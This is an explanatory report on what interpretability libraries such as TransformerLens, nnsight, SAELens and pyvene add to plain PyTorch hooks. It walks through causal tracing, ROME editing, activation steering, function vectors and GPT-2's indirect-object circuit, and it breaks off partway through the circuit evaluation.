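# What TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens and pyvene added to general PyTorch tools for interpretability research

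## What researchers need from the software, and what PyTorch already offered

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks. They run a network on some input, look at the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and often change some of those numbers to see whether the answer changes. TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens and pyvene are open-source Python libraries for this work. All four run on PyTorch, the general-purpose software most AI researchers use to build and train networks. Researchers could read and change a network's internal numbers in PyTorch before any of these libraries existed, so how much the libraries added depends on what PyTorch could already do.

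### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research is on transformer language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay the design out around the residual stream. Each token starts as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them without erasing what was there, so the residual stream is a running sum with one vector per token. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer makes two additions:

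$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and all earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for token $i$ a head gives a weight $a_{ij}$ to every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one. The head adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$ to the stream, where $W$ is a matrix learned for that head in training. The table of weights is called the head's attention pattern, and it is one of the harder things to access.

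The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, computing $g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on one number at a time. The values $g$ outputs are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the stream, so each logit is (rescaling aside) a sum of their separate contributions, and it makes sense to ask what a single head did.

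### Reading and changing activations

The simplest thing a researcher can do with an activation is record its value for later analysis. A common next step is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the recorded value. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that place in the network, but not that the model uses it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, trained probes on a pronoun task in the language model Pythia-6.9B and could predict the gender of a name from almost every component they tried, including ones that probably had no causal role in the task.

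To test whether an activation has a causal role, researchers change it during the forward pass and observe the output. The crudest intervention sets the activation to zero. A subtler one, activation patching, saves an activation from a run on one prompt and copies it into a run on another. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italy run into the Spain run makes Rome a more likely answer, that activation carries information about the country. If the output doesn't change, the activation probably doesn't carry that information, or the model has a second copy elsewhere.

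Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. In an example from the same paper, a small story-writing model continues the opening "Once upon a time there was a". At each generation step, the code adds the vector for the word "happy" or "sad", scaled by 0.3, to every layer's MLP output.

Attribution scores each input token or internal component by how much it contributed to an output. Researchers can delete a token and measure how far the probability of the answer falls, or they can use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change at each input or component. Captum, a Facebook library older than the four in this report, specialises in these scores.

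### How a PyTorch hook works

A PyTorch model consists of nested modules. A module is a named building block, such as a layer or one matrix multiplication within a layer, with its own inputs and outputs. A hook is a user-written function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module runs. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) demonstrates hooks on a module with three inputs and three outputs.

The user registers the function on the module as either a pre-hook, which runs just before the module, or a forward hook, which runs just after it. PyTorch returns an object called a handle. On the next forward pass, PyTorch calls the function with the module's input and, for a forward hook, its output. If the function returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the original for the rest of the computation; otherwise, the function only reads the values. Calling the handle's `remove()` method removes the hook and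 returns the model to normal. In PyTorch's demonstration, the first number in the output is −0.5059. A pre-hook that adds 1 to the inputs changes it to −0.5752, and also adding a forward hook that adds the module's input to its output changes it to −1.0980. Removing both hooks restores the original −0.5059.

Users can do all of this without having written the module or editing its code. PyTorch also has backward hooks, which read or replace gradients in the same way.

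Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a real example. They take Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". Forcing just three neurons to a high value makes the model complete the prompt with the opposite meaning, "lie" where it would otherwise have produced "truth". In plain PyTorch the core of the experiment looks roughly like this:

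```python
def set_three(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_three)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The first two lines define the hook, which takes the module's input and sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. The hook returns nothing because it changes the numbers in place. The next lines find the module inside layer 16 (counting from zero), register the hook, run the model once and remove the hook. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines for the intervention in their layout, compared with three in nnsight.

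The hook is a pre-hook on `down_proj` because no module in Llama's MLP outputs the neuron values. The MLP's own code computes them by multiplying two intermediate results, then passes them to `down_proj`, which turns them back into a residual-stream vector. The pre-hook captures them as the input to `down_proj`. A researcher has to read the model's source code to find this out.

### Where hooks run short

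Hooks give access to a module's inputs and outputs, but not to the values computed in between. For example, a small network in PyTorch's guide applies one module, then a plain function (ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero), then a second module. No hook can attach to the function, but its result is the second module's input, so a pre-hook on that module can access it, as in the Llama example.

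Attention patterns often have no such workaround. Most researchers load open models with the Hugging Face Transformers library, which, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, computes attention in a swappable function kept separate from the model's code. That function computes the attention weights and uses them immediately. Its faster versions rearrange the arithmetic so that the full table of weights never exists in memory. Anyone who wants the table has to switch to the slower "eager" version, as Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp*. A user can also alter a pattern without any specialised library by writing a replacement attention function and registering it with Transformers. But unless the user also registers a matching mask function, Transformers skips the mask, which can let tokens attend to later tokens without raising an error.

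Inconsistent names are a more frequent problem. The list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script that finds its target by name in one model fails visibly on the other. Dumas describes a different change that caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, returned their activations wrapped in a tuple, a Python container. From 4.54 they returned the bare array.

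A typical hook takes item 0 of the output and sets the values at the last token to zero. If the output is a tuple, item 0 is the whole array of activations, and the code works as intended. If the output is a bare array, item 0 holds only the activations for the first text in the batch, and the same line zeroes the last number in each token's vector for that text. The program still runs and the output changes slightly, so the researcher can draw a conclusion from the wrong experiment without noticing.

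Other mistakes come from when hooks fire. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a note on the PyTorch developers' forum, explains that hooks run only when code calls the module itself, not when it calls the module's `forward()` function directly. By default, a pre-hook receives only the inputs passed by position, not those passed by name, according to PyTorch's reference page for global pre-hooks. A hook also fires on every call. A model makes a new forward pass for each token it generates, so a hook meant for the prompt keeps acting on everything the model writes afterwards. Recurrent networks call the same module once for each step of the input, so Wu and colleagues had to add a counter to make an intervention act at only one step. If a researcher forgets to remove a hook, it alters every later run in the same session.

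For many purposes researchers do not need hooks, because Transformers can return some activations by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, setting `output_hidden_states=True` makes a model return one array for the embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) and one for the output of each layer. These arrays are the residual stream at successive depths, though some models rescale the last one before returning it. Setting `output_attentions=True` returns the attention weights of every head in every layer. These settings are enough for probing and much descriptive work. However, the user receives the arrays only after the forward pass has finished, so changing them does not affect the model's answer. The standard outputs also leave out neuron activations and the outputs of single heads.

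An activation patching study in plain PyTorch needs one hook to save a value on the first run and another to insert it on the next, which takes perhaps ten lines of code. Most of the work is in repeating this across layers and tokens. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so patching each layer's output at each token of a seven-token prompt takes 336 runs, and each run needs hooks registered and removed at the right place. Early researchers in the field worked this way, as Dumas notes, so every group ended up with its own code.

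### Who built the libraries

The five libraries have rather different parents.

- Captum comes from Facebook AI, which employed everyone who signed Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*. The team was presenting it by 2019.
- Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it. A 2024 copy of its introduction on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, credits Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic, as the inspiration for its core features. During the test phase of version 3 the project reported on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, that it had money for full-time development until the end of the year.
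- Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others in David Bau's group at Northeastern University wrote nnsight, with the first code in 2023. The US National Science Foundation supports it through a research award. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a large AI safety programme, supported six of the paper's authors, and smaller grants came through Manifund and a postdoctoral fellowship.
- Researchers at Stanford and a small group called Pr(Ai)²R published pyvene in March 2024, under the account of Stanford's natural language processing group. Their paper names no funder.
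- Joseph Bloom began SAELens, which dates in its public form from 2024, and Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin joined him. Its finances have left less of a trail. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find, is a close neighbour and did live partly on safety money: *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* lists the Long-Term Future Fund and Superalignment Fast Grants among its donors.

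TransformerLens can fairly be called AI safety's own tool. People in that field tend to speak of all the specialised libraries this way, but the description fits pyvene poorly. Wu and colleagues present pyvene as a help to model editing, steering, robustness and interpretability, and it grew out of a university language-processing group with its own research on causality in networks. The description fits nnsight only partly. Its developers' main complaint is that few scientists can afford to study large models, which is a concern about access to research equipment, and a public science agency funded part of their work. Captum was meant for a different audience from the start. Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles, and its package page lists interpretability researchers, model developers and engineers with products to maintain.

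Even if safety donors had never taken an interest in interpretability, pyvene would quite likely exist in much the same form, and some version of nnsight might exist too.

### Three questions about each library

The counterfactual value of a library is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Counting the papers that used the library does not measure this, because some would have appeared anyway. For each piece of research, it helps to ask whether anyone could have done it without the library, how much more work or risk of error it would have involved, and how many people would have done it and how soon.

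For experiments on a researcher's own machine, the answer to the first question is nearly always yes, because the libraries are themselves PyTorch programs. pyvene attaches hooks that fetch and set activations, and nnsight wraps PyTorch's modules and operations. A patient programmer could do by hand whatever the libraries do to a local model, in the worst case by copying the model's source file and inserting a line where no hook can reach. Conversely, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues promise that any experiment written with standard hooks will also work in nnsight.

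The libraries also don't make the computation itself much faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples in four packages, including baukit, a light set of utilities that David Bau released in 2022. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four took about a third of a second. TransformerLens was slower on GPT-2 XL, at 0.21 seconds against 0.07 for the others, and it took around 21 seconds to load the Llama model, while the others took between 4.5 and 6. The test didn't include bare hooks, but they would probably have taken about as long as baukit. Fiotto-Kaufman's team advises people who run models on their own hardware to choose a library for its usability and features.

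The first question matters more when the model is too big for the researcher's hardware. A network with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, however well the researcher writes the hooks. Whether researchers can run an experiment on such a model may depend on access to someone else's machines.

For local work, the other two questions therefore matter most. Saving three lines of typing helps only a little. Errors are probably the bigger problem, because bugs like the tuple one produce plausible results, and a library with tests can catch them once for everybody. Dumas's package, which is built on top of nnsight, caught that bug on the first day. Libraries also bring errors of their own. TransformerLens, for example, rewrites each model in its own code, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original.

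A library's effect on how many people could do this research, and how soon, is the hardest to determine because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Dates help, since research done before a library existed did not need it. Anthropic had Garcon before outsiders had TransformerLens, which suggests that a well-staffed laboratory will build such a tool when it needs one, while a student working alone may give up or pick another topic. The alternative to any one library was also seldom PyTorch alone. By the spring of 2024, researchers could also choose baukit, Evan Lloyd's graphpatch or OpenAI's Transformer Debugger. If nobody had written pyvene, most of its users would probably have used one of those or nnsight.

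## Research done with plain hooks: locating facts and steering towards truthful answers

Some of the best-known interpretability results of 2022 and 2023 came from groups that used none of the four libraries. Most of the laborious parts of their work had little to do with hooks.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model recalls a fact. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that compares three runs on one prompt:

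1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the activations at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle, so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

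The result is the amount of probability that the one activation brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The team repeated this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream vector around layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. This early site was the new finding. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

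To find out which component was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored a residual-stream vector while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, so those layers seem to matter because the MLPs above them use their output. The team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

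Traces of GPT-J (six billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, though some individual facts were exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows" rather than the last word.

### Editing the fact, and a misleading average

Meng's team then tried to change facts by editing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the set of neuron activations that the subject produces, averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, which the researchers find by gradient descent. The edit is

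$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The new matrix satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories.

After being edited with 7,500 deliberately false statements, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it still gave the true answer a higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, this fell to 40.4%. Edits generalised best at middle layers and at the last subject token, the same places the researchers had identified by tracing,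 and they took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

The confirmation was based on averages, and a fact-by-fact comparison did not support it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at a range of layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effect for that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

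Part of the reason is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for other editing methods and for stricter measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. Even when the researchers redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

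The traces are still valid evidence of which activations carry the information during a forward pass, and they correctly suggested the last subject token as the place to edit. The mistake was to infer that a layer is the right one to change because the information passes through it. Better software would not have caught this, because the hooks worked as intended.

### What baukit adds to a hook

Causal tracing works well with hooks because the embeddings, layers, MLPs and attention blocks are all modules, and a hook can read or replace a module's output. A pre-hook can read the neuron activations that ROME needs, as in the earlier Llama example.

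The paper by Meng's team, published in February 2022 before any of the four libraries was available, describes the restoration step as hooking the model. The code very likely relied on a helper by David Bau, one of the two lead authors. His *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model*, a single file last updated in April 2022, wraps PyTorch's `register_forward_hook` in two classes, `Trace` for one module and `TraceDict` for several. Both classes later became part of *baukit*, which Bau introduces as a kit of his "secret tools" for research prototyping.

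With these classes, the core of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL looks roughly like this:

```python
names = ["transformer.wte", "transformer.h.15"]

with Trace(model, names[1], clone=True) as clean:
    model(**prompt)

def edit(output, layer):
    if layer == names[0]:
        output[:, subject] += noise
    else:
        output[0][:, last] = clean.output[0][:, last]
    return output

with TraceDict(model, names, edit_output=edit):
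    logits = model(**prompt).logits
```

The first `with` block runs the model normally and keeps a copy of layer 15's output. The `edit` function adds noise to the subject's embeddings and restores the saved vector at the subject's last token. The final block runs the model with both changes.

`Trace` adds a few conveniences to a raw hook. It finds a module from its name and raises an error if the name doesn't exist. It removes the hook when the block ends, even if the program crashes partway. It can copy an activation before the network overwrites it, or keep the gradient. It can also stop the forward pass once the wanted layer has run, which saves time when a researcher only needs activations from early layers.

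With baukit, users still have to handle module names that differ between models, and values computed inside a module are as hard to reach as before. The edit function receives whatever the module returns, so the code above needs `output[0]`, and baukit doesn't prevent the tuple bug.

Meng's team therefore had to handle each model separately. An early version of its repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, supports only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers also had to find the subject's tokens in each prompt and repeat the restoration for every combination of layer and token. A seven-token prompt needs 336 restorations per map, so three maps (residual stream, MLP and attention) for each of 1,000 such prompts would take about a million, and the team averaged over ten samples of noise. This required a lot of computing but only a few nested loops of code. Building the test set, with 21,919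 records and several kinds of prompt in each, was probably far more work than writing the hooks, and no interpretability library would have supplied it.

### Steering a model towards truthful answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues used hooks to change what a model writes. They studied Meta's LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Models trained on web text often repeat these misconceptions, but they suspected that the models' activations might still distinguish true answers from false ones.

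They began by training a probe on each attention head's output at the end of many question-and-answer pairs, to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. For each of these, they calculated a direction $\theta$ from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. While the model generated text, they added a multiple of that direction to the head's output $o$ at every new token:

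$$o \;\rightarrow\; o + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the head's activations normally vary along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

That score needs careful interpretation because a model can count as truthful on this test by declining to answer. Li and colleagues found that a stronger push made the model less helpful, so they had to tune $\alpha$ to balance truthfulness and helpfulness. On the original LLaMA model, putting a few good answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention alone, and combining them worked slightly better still. Later researchers have found that steering methods in general are brittle and sometimes harm a model's other abilities.

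Heads are a little harder to reach than layers, because in most Hugging Face models no module outputs the result of a single head. The attention code joins the outputs of all heads into one long vector and passes it to a final matrix. A researcher can read this vector with a pre-hook on that matrix and cut out the part that belongs to each head. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, each of a layer's 32 heads has 128 of the vector's 4,096 numbers. The researcher can also copy the model's source file and insert a module that returns its input unchanged, so that a hook has something to attach to.

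According to SourcePulse's *honest_llama*, a summary of the project's repository, the team first used baukit and later moved to pyvene to support more models. The experiment predates pyvene, which made it easier to repeat on new models. Causal tracing also predates pyvene. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced the Space Needle example in pyvene more than a year and a half after the original.

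A finished intervention of this kind may not need hooks. Adding the same vector to a head's output at every token has the same effect as adding a constant after the next matrix, so researchers can save that constant as a bias in the model's weights and run the steered model with ordinary software.

### Extracting a task from examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a good model answers "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that represent the task itself, in this case "give the opposite".

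Their procedure resembles causal tracing, with heads in place of layers. They averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A head was influential if this made the right answer more likely. In GPT-J they took the ten most influential heads and added their average outputs for the task to get a single vector, the function vector.

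Adding this vector about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

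Todd and colleagues used standard Hugging Face models. Bau was a co-author, and the team most likely used baukit for the hooks. Their largest model, Llama 2 70B, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so testing every head means 5,120 separate substitutions per prompt. A university group with enough hardware could do that in 2023 with light tools, but baukit would not have helped a group that lacked the hardware.

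### Hooks after the libraries

Researchers still use these methods. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies function vectors to negated sentences to test whether a vector built from some examples helps a model handle new ones. The intervention adds one vector to the residual stream, which a single hook on one layer can do.

Some developers also still build directly on hooks. The documentation of steering_vectors, a small library for adding vectors to Hugging Face models, explains why it uses hooks rather than wrapping layers in custom code. Wrapping requires a new wrapper for each model and type of layer, and it changes the model's structure in ways that can surprise users, while a hook leaves the structure alone. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) make the related point that editing a model's source code to return extra activations is slow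 and error-prone, especially across many models. A newer package, *tdhook*, also uses PyTorch hooks. Much like `Trace`, it works within a temporary block, where it applies attribution and other interpretability methods to ordinary PyTorch models.

Researchers don't need a specialised library for experiments that only read, replace or add to a module's input or output, in a few models that fit on their own machines. These experiments include probing, patching layers and MLPs, steering with a fixed vector and, with some extra slicing, work on single heads. Editing weights doesn't require a library either, since weights are ordinary PyTorch parameters. For all this work, the libraries mainly save researchers from having to learn each model's layout and rewrite the same loops.

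The people who did this early research were not typical users, though. Bau had spent years writing tools for looking inside networks, and worked on both causal tracing and function vectors. Li's team could build on his helper. Their success is good evidence that an experienced group didn't need TransformerLens or pyvene for these experiments, but much weaker evidence that a student who had never written a hook could have managed without them. Such a student might have spent the first month of a project on problems like working out why a layer's output was a tuple.

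## Finding circuits in GPT-2 with TransformerLens

TransformerLens removes much of that early work by giving the researcher a different copy of the model. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that open-source software was good for training and running models but offered little for looking inside them. He wanted to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible. In the best-known early studies using the library and its forerunner, researchers looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A circuit is a small set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task.

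### One transformer for many models

The original design centres on HookedTransformer, a single PyTorch transformer with settings for the differences between model families. When a user requests a model by name, the library fetches the trained weights, rearranges them and loads them into HookedTransformer. According to the demo notebook, the library supports more than 40 models, and a script written for one usually runs on another once the user changes the model name.

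The rearranging matters most for attention. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query (64 in GPT-2 small), and the softmax turns the scores into the attention weights. Another matrix turns $z_i$ into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. Hugging Face's GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in one large multiplication. HookedTransformer uses a separate matrix for each of the three and gives the heads their own axis, so a researcher can select head 7 by its index.

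Each of these intermediate results passes through a hook point, the same kind of do-nothing module that researchers otherwise had to add to a copied source file. Hook points have the same names in every model. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the first layer. `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` holds the queries, and for a ten-token prompt its shape is [1, 10, 12, 64], for one prompt, ten tokens, 12 heads and 64 numbers in each query. `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention patterns, one ten-by-ten table per head. Keys, values, head outputs and neurons have hook points too.

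Two functions cover most experiments. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits and a cache of every activation, indexed by name. To save memory, the user can cache only certain hook points and stop the run after a chosen layer. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of hook points, each with a function that reads or replaces the activation there. It attaches the functions, runs the model once and then removes the functions. In one example from the notebook, zeroing the values of a single head in the first layer raises the model's average loss on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453.

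The cleanup isn't foolproof. If a user's function crashes halfway through, the hooks can stay on the model until the user calls `reset_hooks()`.

Another example in the notebook uses attention patterns to find induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, for instance, they help the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". The example runs the model on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measures how much each head attends from a repeated token to the one that followed its first occurrence. Head 5 in layer 5 (counting both from zero) scores very highly.

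### Simplifying the weights

By default HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights into an equivalent but simpler form. The complication it removes is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies whenever a component reads from the residual stream. For a vector $x$ with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

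where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A matrix multiplication always follows. TransformerLens therefore folds $\gamma$ into that matrix and $\beta$ into a bias, which leaves the result the same. It also centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that $\bar x$ is always zero. Only the division by $\sigma$ remains, and it has its own hook point.

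This makes direct logit attribution easy. The method splits a logit into the amounts that separate components add to it. Let $o_c$ be the output of component $c$ at the last token, and let $w_A$ be the column of the processed output matrix that belongs to token $A$. The final residual stream is the sum of all the $o_c$, so the difference between two logits is

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot (w_A - w_B)}{\sigma} + (b_A - b_B)$$

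The sum includes terms for the heads, the MLPs, the embeddings and the components' own biases. If a head's output has a dot product of 30 with $w_A - w_B$ and $\sigma$ is 15, the head directly adds 2 to the logit difference.

The final bias $b$ can also affect the results. In GPT-2 small, after folding, it is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary", all else being equal. Someone studying sentences about John and Mary could easily mistake this difference for the effect of a circuit.

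A researcher could get the same attributions from the original weights by applying $\gamma$ and subtracting the mean by hand. This takes only a few lines of code, but forgetting a step gives wrong numbers that look reasonable. However, the default processing can confuse users who compare their activations with Hugging Face's and find that they differ. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 3, which wraps Hugging Face's own models instead of rewriting them, leaves the processing off by default.

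### Patching one sentence into another

The notebook's main example compares two prompts that both begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the corrupted prompt continues "John gave a bottle of milk to".

The correct next word is "John" for the clean prompt and "Mary" for the corrupted one. The measure is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last token. It is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so the model favors the correct name on both. The clean value is further from zero, probably in part because of the bias towards "John".

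The experiment copies one residual-stream vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, then measures how far this moves the answer towards John:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - (-2.738)}{4.276 - (-2.738)}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A patched run with a logit difference of 0.769 would score 0.5, since $(0.769 + 2.738)/7.014 = 0.5$.

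The code is short:

```python
_, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)

def patch(resid, hook, position):
    resid[:, position] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, position]
    return resid

for layer in range(12):
    for position in range(clean_tokens.shape[1]):
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_tokens, fwd_hooks=[
            (f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_pre",
             partial(patch, position=position))])
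```

With the start marker, the prompt has 17 tokens, so the loop makes 204 runs. The prompts differ only in the second mention of a name, so patching that token before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one and must score 1. Patching any earlier token must score 0, because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are identical in both runs. The information that distinguishes the prompts stays at the second mention until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model uses it to choose an answer.

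### The indirect-object circuit

Residual-stream patching shows where the information is, but not which heads move it or how. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked this out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) for the same task, which they named indirect object identification. In their standard example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

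The researchers started at the output and worked backwards, using a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen part of the model receives from that head. To test how a head affects the queries of some later heads, they ran the original sentence with the head's output taken from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie. They held all other heads at their original outputs and saved the resulting queries. They then inserted only those queries into another run of the original sentence. A drop in the logit difference showed that the head mattered through those queries.

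They found 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend straight to the first one and signal the same thing |
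| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the last token, read this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to names like the name movers, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

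In these labels, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

The researchers ran further tests to support each label. For the name movers, they passed a name's vector directly through a head's value and output matrices and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also compared the name movers' attention with projections of the heads' outputs onto the logits, but without the proper LayerNorm scaling. They acknowledged this flaw and said that attempts to approximate the scaling gave similar results.

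Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over. Direct logit attribution would have correctly credited the name movers with much of the answer in a normal run, but it would have poorly predicted the effect of removing them. The team suspected that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

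To test the whole explanation, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. Three tests followed:

- For faithfulness, they compared the circuit with the full model. It had a logit difference 0.46 lower, and so kept 87% of the model's performance.
- For completeness, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.
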